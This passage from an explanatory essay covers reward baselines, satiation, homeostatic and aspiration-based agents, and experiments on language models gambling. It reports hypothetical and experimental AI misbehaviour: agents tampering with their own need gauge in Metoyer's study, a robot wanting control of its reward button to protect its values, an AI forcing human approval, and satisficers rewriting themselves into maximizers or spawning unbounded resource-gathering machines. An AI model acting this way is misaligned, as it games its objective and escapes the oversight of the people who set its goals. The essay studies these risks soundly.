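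Centring speeds up learning, especially when the system looks far ahead, and makes the system less sensitive to a constant added to all rewards. It doesn't change which action is best unless the system can end the task, and the same is true of the fixed aspiration in Dubey and colleagues' agents.

PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2016, adjusts the scale as well as the centre. Earlier programs for Atari games cut every positive reward to 1, so in *Ms. Pac-Man* a pellet worth 10 points counted as much as a ghost worth 200. PopArt keeps the real scores but has the network predict them in standardised units, using the mean and standard deviation of recent results.

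PopArt preserves the network's forecasts when those units change. Suppose recent results have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network outputs 1, a forecast of 12. Later the mean is 1,100 and the standard deviation is 100. The same output would now stand for 1,200, although the network has learned nothing new about this situation. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer so that it outputs −10.88, which still stands for 12. This is scale recalibration without any change in the underlying judgement. A person who rates her life 7 both before and after a lottery win might be doing the reverse, keeping the number while its meaning changes.

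Rescaling only changes the units when a system trains on one game. When it trains on several, rescaling also changes the games' relative priority in training, because it stops the game with the biggest scores from dominating what the system learns. GRPO's division has a similar effect across maths problems.

### Happiness as prediction error

If learning signals fade the way pleasure does, one could call the signal itself the system's happiness. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do so, leaving aside whether the agent feels anything:

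happiness = reward + γ × new forecast − old forecast

The forecasts cover all future reward, and γ is the discount factor. In their scheme, reward corresponds to pleasure, which can occur without happiness. They imagine a passenger who gets a free drink just as she hears that the plane's engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her forecast drops sharply, so on balance she is unhappy.

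They also have a formal reason for distinguishing the two. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, so it would be odd if it made the agent permanently happier. Under their definition, the agent is happier only until its forecasts adjust to the higher rewards.

An agent can be happy in two ways, by being lucky or by having expected too little. When it knows its world, it no longer expects too little, and its luck averages out to zero. If the world is also deterministic, there is no luck, and the agent's happiness is exactly zero at every step. For example, the system that always picks B expects 12 and gets 12. Its happiness would also be zero if it expected and got 1,300, but it would still choose 1,300 over 12, so zero happiness in this sense doesn't show that an agent has had enough.

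Daswani and Leike think their definition matches the hedonic treadmill. They cite the studies of lottery winners and accident victims, but those studies fit complete adaptation less well than Daswani and Leike suggest. They also tested the definition on data that Rutledge and colleagues collected with a smartphone game. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's reported happiness, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge and colleagues' formula and 0.59 for one that adds up recent rewards. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because players' expected winnings were about zero, which made rewards and prediction errors nearly the same.

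An agent's happiness fades only if it keeps updating its forecasts. In one of their examples, an agent enters a state that gives a reward of 2 at every step, after expecting almost no reward there. With the learning rate they chose, its happiness falls by 5 per cent a step. If the agent never updates its forecasts, its happiness stays at about 2.

An agent that pursued happiness itself could keep its forecasts low so that everything pleasantly surprised it. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) uses the link between happiness and pleasant surprise more carefully. The agent chooses goals for the prediction error it expects from them, so a goal stops attracting the agent once it has mastered it.

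### What reward leaves behind

The hope that trained systems will be as moderate as people depends on what reward does to a learner. Alex Turner, who with Quintin Pope describes human values as shards formed through reward, argued in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a trained system need not want reward at all. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as spotting rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has little reason to press it, because thoughts about the button have never led to a reward. (Pope, whose conversations with Turner prompted the essay, remarks that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop others from changing its values.)

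One objection is that training selects for systems that collect a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim in life.

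The same ambiguity affects the system that settled on B. It may have learned "choose B" or "choose whatever gives the most reward," and both rules produce the same behavior in training. If an option worth 13 then appeared, only a system that had learned the second rule would take it. Neither the size of the rewards nor the height of the baseline shows which rule the system learned.

Textbook theorems guarantee that some learners end up maximizing reward, but they assume the learner tries every action in every situation. Turner observes that a person who learned this way would cross the world to take cocaine, and that any real machine that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

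Turner specified in 2023 that the argument concerns the policy gradient without a model of the environment. It does not cover a system that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the highest, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms. Turner also acknowledges that varied training could strengthen thoughts about reward itself, since reward is common to every task, and that some people care about pleasure for its own sake.

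Even if Turner and Pope are right, a system can have many values and still have no limit on how much it wants of each. Turner gives the example of learning not to buy pizza when nearly full. People can learn this because pizza becomes less rewarding as they eat. Suppose the slices are worth 10, 6, 2 and −3, and stopping is worth 0. A learner that can tell how much it has eaten will learn to stop after three. If every slice were worth 5, it would never learn to stop, and a baseline that had risen to 5 would not help, because it would be subtracted from the value of eating and stopping alike. The usual baselines imitate only habituation, but to learn a limit the system needs satiation, a reward that drops when it has had enough.

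### Circuits that keep running

Human satiation comes partly from parts of the brain that experience does little to change. In *Two subsystems*, part of an introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, the researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90 per cent of its volume, and a steering subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. According to *Big picture of motivation*, from the same series, the steering subsystem receives information about pain and the body's energy supply and sends out signals that train the rest of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the steering subsystem a teacher inside the brain.

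*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two kinds of learning that continue throughout life. One changes what a person believes, as when she learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other changes what she wants. If she tries a new activity and enjoys it, she will want to do it again, and if she becomes depressed and no longer enjoys it, she may stop wanting to do it. Her body's responses can therefore keep correcting her values, even in middle age.

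This is a serious problem for the inference from people to machines. If human moderation depends on circuits that keep signaling hunger, tiredness or pain, a system that learned from reward for a few months and then stopped learning would have only whatever moderation it had acquired by then.

Byrnes, however, doesn't think lifelong updating would make an AI moderate. For a future AI with separate systems for beliefs and desires, he expects continued updating to fit its desires ever more closely to its reward function, including the function's mistakes. If the function rewarded human approval, the AI might learn to force people to approve. The steering circuits restrain eating because they respond to a full stomach. If they gave the same signal for every mouthful, keeping them running would only strengthen the appetite.

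Turning off the updating also causes problems. A person faced with a strange new technology can think about it from several angles and notice how she feels, which draws on her innate reactions again. An AI with frozen desires would have to apply old concepts such as "human flourishing" to cases they never covered, and Byrnes expects it to make surprisingly blatant mistakes. A reader of the post replied that Claude models already reason about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they picked up from human writing and later training. That is some evidence that a system can manage without innate reactions, at least in cases not too far from what people have written about.

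### After the weights stop changing

Most deployed language models have fixed weights, so using them doesn't change what they learned. They also no longer have a baseline. The critic and the code that averages each group of rewards are part of the training software, and an ordinary conversation provides no reward to compare with a baseline. If such a model learned to choose B, it will keep choosing B in similar situations, and repeating the choice will neither weaken nor strengthen that preference.

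A network with fixed weights can still respond differently as its input grows. For example, it might forecast the next payoff by averaging all the payoffs in the conversation so far. After ten payoffs of 10 it would forecast 10, and after ten more of 12 it would forecast 11. Daswani and Leike's definition allows for this, because the agent's forecast depends on its whole history. By their measure, even a network with fixed weights could adapt to good results.

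But a network can forecast its results without treating the forecast as a standard to meet. To act like the woman whose old income came to look like hardship, it would also have to treat past results as a minimum and work harder when it fell short. It might have learned to do this in training, or from text in which many people describe doing it, but it might equally have learned to stop once a task is done.

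A standard that an AI system adopts during a conversation normally disappears when the conversation ends. An agent that saves notes between sessions could carry it forward, for instance by recording its best score and reading it before the next attempt. Developers can also train the next version based on how the current one performed. The standard then changes between versions, and the developers decide whether the previous version's best result is good enough.

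## Artificial agents designed to have enough

What a robot does after filling a water tank depends on how its designers defined the goal. In one design, it waits until the level drops. In another, it does nothing more until someone gives it a new task. In a third, it stops working on tanks once it has learned how to fill them, and looks for something else to learn. In all three designs, the robot reaches a point where it stops trying to fill the tank, which can't happen if its baseline keeps rising.

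### Reward as the relief of a need

A homeostatic objective is the goal of keeping a quantity near a target, so that too much is as bad as too little. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used such an objective to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. Their model first measures how far the body is from its ideal state, a distance they call drive:

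D = (Σ |targetᵢ − levelᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over everything the body regulates, such as temperature and blood sugar, and the exponents n and m set how steeply drive rises with distance. Reward is the drop in drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

If n is twice m and only one quantity matters, drive is the square of the distance. Here is what a robot would earn if its tank held 4 units, its target were 10 and each trip added 2:

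| | Water | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 36 | |
| First trip | 6 | 16 | +20 |
| Second trip | 8 | 4 | +12 |
| Third trip | 10 | 0 | +4 |
| Fourth trip | 12 | 4 | −4 |

This is the kind of reward that would teach a learner to stop eating pizza. The first three rewards add up to 36, which was the drive at the start. The robot can never earn more than that in total, because each drive after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

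(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D₍T₎) = D₀ − D₍T₎

Drive can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed D₀. If the robot discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, and ends at its target or carries on indefinitely, the total becomes:

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot therefore gets the most reward by keeping its drive as low as possible from the start. It can't gain by draining the tank in order to refill it. Letting out 2 units reduces its reward by 4, and with a discount of 1 per cent a step, refilling the tank on the next step adds only 3.96. Without discounting, the two would cancel, and the robot would get the same total reward whether it left the tank alone or repeatedly emptied and refilled it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is one reason why animals discount the future.

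Such an agent also avoids large gambles. With 8 units in the tank, a certain gain of 2 brings its drive to zero, while an even chance of gaining 4 or nothing leaves its drive at 4 either way. An urgent need also reduces the benefit of meeting a lesser one. If drive is the straight-line distance from the ideal state, an animal that lacks only 3 units of water lowers its drive by 3 when it drinks them. If it also lacks 4 units of food, the same drink lowers its drive by only 1, from 5 to 4.

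However, the cap limits reward but not effort. A homeostatic agent still maximizes, and if its tank sometimes leaked, it might put great effort into preventing leaks, like the agent with the cauldron. The target also has to stay fixed. Keramati and Gutkin used a fixed target, and suggest that one that adapted to experience might explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity. If the robot's target rose by 2 each time the robot reached it, each rise would subtract 4 from its reward and each trip would add 4. Its total reward would still never exceed 36, but it would keep hauling water forever.

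A second source of reward can also weaken the limit. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus, T, for very tasty food, which the animal gets whether or not it is hungry. If drive is the squared distance from the target and each portion raises the body's level by K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the target by T/(2K). With portions of 2 and a bonus of 8, an animal with a target of 10 would stop eating at 12, because the penalty for another portion would outweigh the bonus. The limit rises as K gets smaller, and nothing would limit how much the animal ate of a treat that had no effect on its body.

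Animals also have to estimate, mainly from taste, how well food and drink will meet their needs. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight into the stomach. They think animals like saccharin, which contains no calories, because its sweetness leads them to overestimate how far it will reduce their hunger. An artificial agent could also overestimate how far something will meet its needs.

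### When an agent can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can relieve its needs without doing its job. In a small grid, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, which shrank the longer the agent took. The agent also had three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need began at 0.5 and usually grew a little with every step. Drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, or 0.75 at the start, so an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 by relieving its needs.

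Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and in some runs added an action that set all three needs to zero. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, where the agent had to reach a ball behind a locked door, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 with it, though Metoyer had expected about 6 successes.

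It would be natural to conclude that the agents had found a better deal than the task. They hadn't. Metoyer worked out what different routes would earn on 200 layouts of each grid. On the first grid, the best route found to the goal, which included one or two resets, was worth at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents earned about 0.7. An agent that maximized this reward would have pressed the reset once or twice and then gone on to the goal. The objective was sound on every layout Metoyer checked, and the fault lay in the learning. (The calculation assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it.)

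The agents acted almost at random instead of concentrating on the reset. When their needs grew slowly, they pressed it on only 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected by chance. Metoyer's untested explanation is that random behaviour already earned nearly all of the 0.75, because an agent that presses the reset by chance every few steps never has much need to relieve. Nearly all the agents also reached the goal by chance at some point, half of them within about the first 27,000 of 2 million steps, but few learned from it. In half of the runs, the training software also divided by the spread of recent results, as GRPO does, so the frequent small rewards for relieving needs may have obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal.

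A small penalty for each press solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they learned it in all 20, though more slowly than agents without a reset. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 runs would succeed at 0.1 as well.

The satiation reward helped agents learn as long as they couldn't tamper with it. In the setting where Metoyer compared all three conditions, agents learned the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 with the satiation reward added, and in 1 when they could also reset their needs. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rewarding useful steps such as picking up the key, because needs that grew back didn't make agents learn faster.

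Even without any reset, capped rewards led to some endless pursuit. When needs grew quickly, many agents on the first grid repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again until time ran out. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 did so. This kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and when Metoyer replayed agents from an even faster rate, their total reward was negative. No agent settled into this habit in the second task.

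Metoyer tested one learning method on two small tasks and didn't vary how strongly the method encourages random behaviour, which could matter a good deal. But one counterexample is enough to show that a proof about the best policy doesn't guarantee what a learner will do, which is close to Turner's point about reward. Designers who rely on satiation also have to protect the gauge that measures it.

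### Passing a target from step to step

An agent could instead calculate a plan that meets a target without maximizing anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this. This work grew out of the SatisfIA project, which *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes as research on agents that satisfy constraints.

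The user chooses one or more quantities to track and states which expected totals are acceptable. For example, a request for ten apples or oranges at no more than a euro each allows any mixture that adds up to ten and costs ten euros or less. The agent only has to make the expected totals fall inside the acceptable set, and it has no score that combines fruit and money.

To do this over many steps, the agent first works backwards from the end of the task to calculate which expected totals it can reach from each situation. Then it works forwards, alternating between two operations.

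In the first step, the robot turns the target for its situation into a target for an action. Suppose it should bring in 6 to 8 buckets on average. It can put out a rain barrel, which leads to an expected total of anywhere from 2 to 12, depending on what it does afterwards. It can also go to the well, which leads to 9 to 12, or to the pond, which leads to 2 to 5. If it picks the barrel, it can keep the target of 6 to 8. If it considers the well, it has to raise the target to 9 to 11 and balance that with a lower target for another action. It can lower the target to 3 to 5 for the pond and toss a coin to choose between the well and the pond, which brings the average back to 6 to 8.

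The second operation turns the action's target into a target for whatever situation follows. With the barrel out, there is an even chance of rain. If it rains, the robot gets 4 buckets and can bring between 0 and 12 more. If it stays dry, the robot starts with nothing and can bring between 0 and 8. The middle of the target, 7, is halfway between the lowest and highest average totals possible with the barrel, 2 and 12. The robot therefore aims for the middle of its range in each case, which is 6 more buckets after rain and 4 if it stays dry. It allows the original margin of 1 on either side, or less if that wouldn't fit. Its totals are about 10 with rain and 4 without, which average 7.

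The robot always passes on what remains to be done as its target. Once it has brought everything it set out to bring, the remainder is around zero, and further trips would take it outside the acceptable range. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* assumes that people give the agent its tasks one at a time, so the agent doesn't raise its own target after a success. In Tsuboya and colleagues' method, by contrast, the target controls only exploration, and the agent still maximizes among the actions it knows.

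With several quantities, the acceptable totals form a shape instead of an interval. With two, the agent finds three plans whose results form a triangle that overlaps this shape, and it can reach any point in the triangle by mixing the plans. The guarantee holds exactly, but only if the agent has a correct model of a finite world in which it never returns to an earlier situation. Dima and colleagues expect that agents could learn the plans by trial and error in larger worlds, and they report encouraging early results for a single quantity.

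An upper limit on the target would rule out the extreme plan for filling the cauldron. If the agent had to fill it with a probability between 95 and 99 per cent, a plan that raised the chance to 99.99 per cent would fail. But if the simplest method already worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the agent would have to spoil some of its attempts on purpose. Designers can avoid this by setting the upper limit at 100 per cent. The extreme plan is then acceptable again, though the agent has no particular reason to choose it.

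Many plans can meet the same target, and Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent use this freedom to choose safer ones. It could prefer actions that resemble what people usually do, or avoid positions from which it could severely disrupt its surroundings. They advise against minimizing unusual behavior, disruptive potential or any similar measure outright, since that would bring back the problem of extreme solutions. They also argue that choosing at random among adequate actions may itself be fairly safe, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This depends on harmful plans being rare among those that meet the target, which may not be true when the target is difficult.

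One of the four, Jobst Heitzig, has since returned to a mild form of maximizing. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) explores agents whose explicit purpose is to empower people.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

An agent that can rewrite its own program might not keep a modest goal. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers a satisficer in Simon's sense, an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a set level. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. If the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes and the level is nine, it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten.

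Armstrong compared a satisficer with a maximizer that has the same utility function. The maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the maximizer's expected result is at least as good. If the satisficer could reach a target by its own plan, it could therefore also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer. This is the simpler way if the plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite its own program. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers find a very good way to forbid them from becoming maximizers.

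A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

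Others replied that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the first offer. She would then act like a maximizer in this game without becoming one, and where several strategies met her target, she could still choose a modest one. Armstrong thought that such a satisficer would still behave as a maximizer in many situations, and that a satisficer that couldn't work out every strategy in advance might rewrite itself as a precaution. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the option to self-modify can harm agents whose rationality is limited, although earlier work had proved it harmless for perfectly rational agents.

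Several readers objected that an agent already at its target has no reason to change. Armstrong accepted this, but pointed out that an agent content from the start would never get anything done. His argument therefore applies to a satisficer that has not yet reached its target.

Another objection was that Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. His satisficer caps the expected number of paperclips, so it would be content with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. If the designers instead cap the count at nine in each outcome before taking the average, that gamble is worth almost nothing. This agent wouldn't want to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would accept such gambles. But as Armstrong replied to a similar proposal, it is already a maximizer with a bounded utility, and so was the agent with the cauldron.

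A satisficer could cause trouble without changing itself. It could build a machine that gathers resources as fast as possible, reach its target with the machine's help, and leave it running. The definition of a satisficer allows this because it doesn't specify which of several adequate plans the agent will choose. That omission is perhaps the more serious problem. Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximizer is among the adequate plans, but it gives little idea of how often a satisficer would choose it, which depends largely on how the agent breaks ties.

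Several targets might protect against this, as they protected the goals on the list of Selten's manager. One reader suggested that an agent with hundreds of targets would find it hard to neglect the rest of what people care about. Armstrong answered that the targets reduce to one, since the agent can track whichever goal is furthest behind. That is mathematically correct, but it doesn't quite address the reader's point that more targets leave fewer ways to do damage.

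In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong later described an agent that is harder to turn into a maximizer. Like the aspiration-based robot, it aims for an expected utility within a range. A satisficer can always become a maximizer because exceeding its target still satisfies it, but this agent fails if its expected utility goes above the upper limit.

Agents designed to have enough can behave oddly. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, one of them will become unavailable at random, and an agent's expected result must lie between 4 and 6. The agent could plan to take 5 over 0, 10 over 5, and 0 over 10. No maximizer would make circular choices like these, but they average 5, which is within the range. Choosing at random between the two remaining actions would also average 5.

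A limit on the average still allows extreme actions. The robot could average its target of 7 buckets by bringing 700 on one day in a hundred and none on the others. Armstrong recognised this weakness, and Dima and colleagues suggest preferring plans whose results vary less. The range doesn't rule out every kind of maximizing either. According to *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, also by Armstrong, an agent of this type that faces no uncertainty could turn itself into a maximizer of a different quantity, which is 1 when the result lies in the range and 0 otherwise. If it later faced uncertainty, it might put unlimited effort into making sure the result lies in the range.

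### Goals that lose their pull

None of these agents decides what to do after it has finished. Gershman's proposal is about that decision. His agent chooses its own goals, each of which is a situation it might bring about, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in the chosen situation. V is the discounted reward it would really collect by pursuing a goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of V. The prediction error at step t, with r for reward and s for the agent's situation, is:

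δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The agent prefers goals from which it expects the largest sum of discounted prediction errors, which Gershman calls U. Written out, the sum is:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
+ [γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)] + [γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)] + …

The first line averages V. In the second, every estimate except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only −V̂(s₀) remains, and:

U = V − V̂

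This is the same kind of cancellation that caps the relief of a need. It requires that the agent's estimates stay fixed, or change only slowly, while it adds up the errors. The robot might face these four goals:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank, which it has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mend the pump, which it could learn to do | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Drain the sea, which it knows is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
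| Clear a pipe, which is harder than it thinks | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The robot chooses the pump. As it learns, its estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and the pull of the goal falls to zero, so it moves on. An agent that maximized V would have kept filling the tank forever.

A goal loses its pull here because the agent has mastered it, however much or little it has obtained. The robot could walk away from a half-empty tank once it knew exactly how to fill it, and a need that requires constant attention would suffer. Gershman offers a version that keeps some of the original value:

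αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

With an α of 0.2, the tank keeps a pull of 0.18 after the robot has mastered it, and the pump keeps 0.12. The robot would still start with the pump, whose initial pull is 0.52, but if it ran out of things to learn, it would return to the tank and maximize in the ordinary way.

While the agent pursues a goal, its estimate stays fixed, so maximizing U is the same as maximizing V, and nothing in the formula steers it away from extreme solutions. Gershman sees the same combination in people, who choose goals freely and then pursue them efficiently. In one study he cites, researchers put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play followed the spiral. Adults can be more persistent. By 2014, Bruce Masters had visited 46,495 pubs, a world record.

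Gershman also cites hedonic adaptation as evidence, including the 1978 study of lottery winners, but that study measured happiness rather than what people went on to pursue. The finding that people prefer tasks on which they are improving is more relevant.

The proposal isn't yet a working algorithm. The agent has access to V̂ but not V, so it has to predict which goals will turn out better than it expects, and Gershman leaves open how well that would work when the number of possible goals is very large. The proposal does guard against one form of cheating, because an agent that made every situation rewarding would soon expect the reward and have no incentive to pursue any of them.

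An agent with this design eventually stops pursuing each goal, but it can keep moving on to new ones. Gershman intends this, because he wants agents that keep learning. The next goal only has to be less familiar than the last, not larger, so the robot might go from pumps to chess. But an agent that has mastered the easy goals has mainly hard ones left. If those take more energy, money or control over its surroundings, its demands could grow even though it never wanted more of any one thing.

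## What language models do with targets and limits

Unlike Gershman's agent, which picks its next goal by a formula, a language model acting as an agent reads a record of what has happened so far and writes its next move. Any target it pursues comes from its instructions, its training or its own earlier answers. Researchers have studied what happens to these targets when models choose between slot machines, gamble, look after a simulated body or rewrite their own instructions.

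A model can raise its target for reasons other than adapting as people do. Suppose one model earns 150 a round for fifty rounds while another earns 100, and both then get 125. If models adapt, the one used to 150 should search for a better option, and the one used to 100 should accept 125. But a model might also keep searching because it was instructed to maximize, because it is continuing a series of rising numbers in its own past answers, or because it has lost track of its original goal in a long conversation. Developers could reword the instructions or hide the old answers, but neither change would help if the model were comparing 125 with the 150 it used to get.

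### When the worse option looks better

Stefano Palminteri, whose experiments with Bavard supported the range rule in people, has also looked for relative values in language models. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) ran five choice tasks on four models. One task described eight slot machines in words, grouped into four fixed pairs. The model picked a machine from one pair, read what both machines had paid, and moved on to another pair. After 60 choices, it also had to choose between machines from different pairs, and it no longer saw what they paid. The prompt included an instruction to maximize payoffs and, at every choice, the full record of earlier results, so the model could have chosen well by comparing the machines' average payoffs.

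One machine paid $18 on average and always appeared beside a worse one, while another paid $21 and always appeared beside a better one. In a version of the task with only these two pairs, GPT-4 chose between the $18 and $21 machines in 57 runs and picked the $21 machine once. When the prompt spelled out which machine in each pair had paid more, the other three models strongly preferred the $18 machine even to one that paid $33.

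A learning rule that mixes two kinds of value describes most of the choices well:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value is a payoff's position, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the lowest and highest payoffs seen anywhere in the task. The relative value is 1 for the better payoff in a pair and 0 for the worse. Payoffs ran from about $12 to $39, so the $18 machine has an absolute value of 0.22 and the $21 machine 0.33. With the plain prompt, ω averaged 0.11 across models and tasks. At that weight, the two machines have nearly equal combined values, 0.31 for the $18 machine and 0.30 for the $21 machine. When the prompt spelled out the comparisons, ω averaged 0.26, which gives the $18 machine a higher value, 0.42 compared with 0.25. The models also learned about three times as fast from results that confirmed their current preference.

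Spelling out the comparisons raised the models' accuracy within the original pairs from 75 to 82 per cent but lowered it in the later test from 77 to 73 per cent, a trade-off that people also show.

This bias resembles contrast more than habituation. The $18 machine gained value because its neighbour was worse, whereas habituation would have lowered its value through repeated exposure. A model with this bias mistakenly settles for less than it could have, so the bias limits pursuit.

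A preference for relative value may also arise without reward training. Gemma 7B, which had been trained only to predict text, chose the machine with the higher relative value 91 per cent of the time when the prompt spelled out the comparisons. A perfect chooser would have done so 62.5 per cent of the time.

The bias may not be a settled preference. Hayes and colleagues told the models not to explain their choices, and in earlier work the bias almost disappeared when the prompt first asked for an estimate of the expected payoffs. They ran the main experiments in spring 2024, and many of today's models reason before they answer, which might also reduce the bias. Greater ability alone may not reduce it, since GPT-4, the most advanced of the four models, had the strongest bias overall.

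### Raised targets in a losing game

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) asked six models how much money would be enough while the models gambled, a question not included in the slot-machine tasks. Each model started with $100 and, in every round, could leave with its money or stake some of it on one of three gambles. In the version for models with downloadable weights, the safest gamble paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, and the riskiest paid 9 times the stake one time in ten. Every gamble lost money on average, so the best plan was to leave at once.

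In half of the games, the model was also asked to set its own goal. It raised its target in 48 to 50 per cent of these games, compared with 11 to 17 per cent of the others, and bankruptcies rose from about 19 to 36 per cent. Telling the model to maximize reward, without asking it to set a goal, did not change bankruptcies. The first number in each table cell is for games without the request for a goal, and the second is for games with it.

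| Model | Games with a raised target (%) | Games ending in bankruptcy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4 → 64.6 | 16.1 → 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.1 → 51.6 | 5.9 → 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8 → 54.1 | 51.4 → 67.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.6 → 67.0 | 21.4 → 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 → 20.0 | 7.0 → 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 → 35.2 | 10.6 → 10.9 |

The increase in raised targets is partly due to how they were counted, since a model that never states a target can't raise one. Lee and colleagues counted phrases such as "reach $150" as targets even when the prompt hadn't asked for any. When they counted only goals that a model stated outright, the rate of raised targets was about zero if the prompt didn't ask for a target and 25 to 37 per cent if it did. It is more informative that models often failed to keep the targets they had set.

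Raising a target did not always lead to bankruptcy. Gemma raised its target in about a third of the games where it set one, yet it went bankrupt no more often than before.

A distant target can make a risky gamble look attractive. A win on a $10 stake brings a profit of $8 from the safest gamble and $80 from the riskiest, so a model that aims for $180 could get there with a single lucky win. The share of choices that went to the riskiest gamble did rise, from between 26 and 32 per cent to between 38 and 42 per cent. (The exact figures are uncertain because many GPT replies broke off before the final decision, and the software then took the last option they mentioned.)

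#### After wins or after losses

People typically raise their aspirations after a success, and at least some of the time the models also raised their targets after reaching them. Lee and colleagues ran a check that counted a rise only if the model's balance had already reached the old target. All four commercial models still raised their targets more often when the prompt had asked for a goal. In one game, GPT-4o mini had $200 and announced a new target of at least $500.

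Models also set new targets after losses. In another game, GPT-4o mini had $70 left and aimed to recover to $100, its starting amount. That target resembles the exile's lost estate more than a standard that rises with success. The researchers do not report how many of the target increases followed wins and how many followed losses, so it is unclear how much of the pattern resembles human aspiration.

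Players of their slot-machine game also lose 10 per cent of each stake on average. When models could choose their stakes, the share of their money that they bet rose by 58 per cent after a single loss and by 28 per cent after a single win. Part of the rise after a loss is automatic, because the same bet is a larger share of a smaller balance. Even so, losses seem to have increased the models' risk-taking at least as much as wins did.

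Raising the target in such a game lowers the best possible chance of reaching it. A player with $200 has at most a 40 per cent chance of turning it into $500, whatever her strategy, because her average final balance can't exceed $200. The model that set the $500 target already had $200 that it could have kept without risk.

#### Instructions and examples

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the rises in targets. In the slot-machine game, the instruction to set a target appeared again in later rounds. A model that has just reached its target almost has to name a higher one to follow that instruction. In a fairer test, researchers would ask for a target only at the start and later offer the model the chance to stop.

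Other instructions had large effects. Lee and colleagues told some models that playing the slot machine lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When the models could choose their stakes, this reduced the share of games ending in bankruptcy from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini and from 82 to 47 per cent for Llama.

Being able to change the stake mattered even more. When the game fixed the stake at $70, Llama went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games. It went bankrupt in 5 per cent when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85 per cent when it could choose again every round, although its average bet was smaller. Llama could apparently set a sensible stake but could not stick to it after losing.

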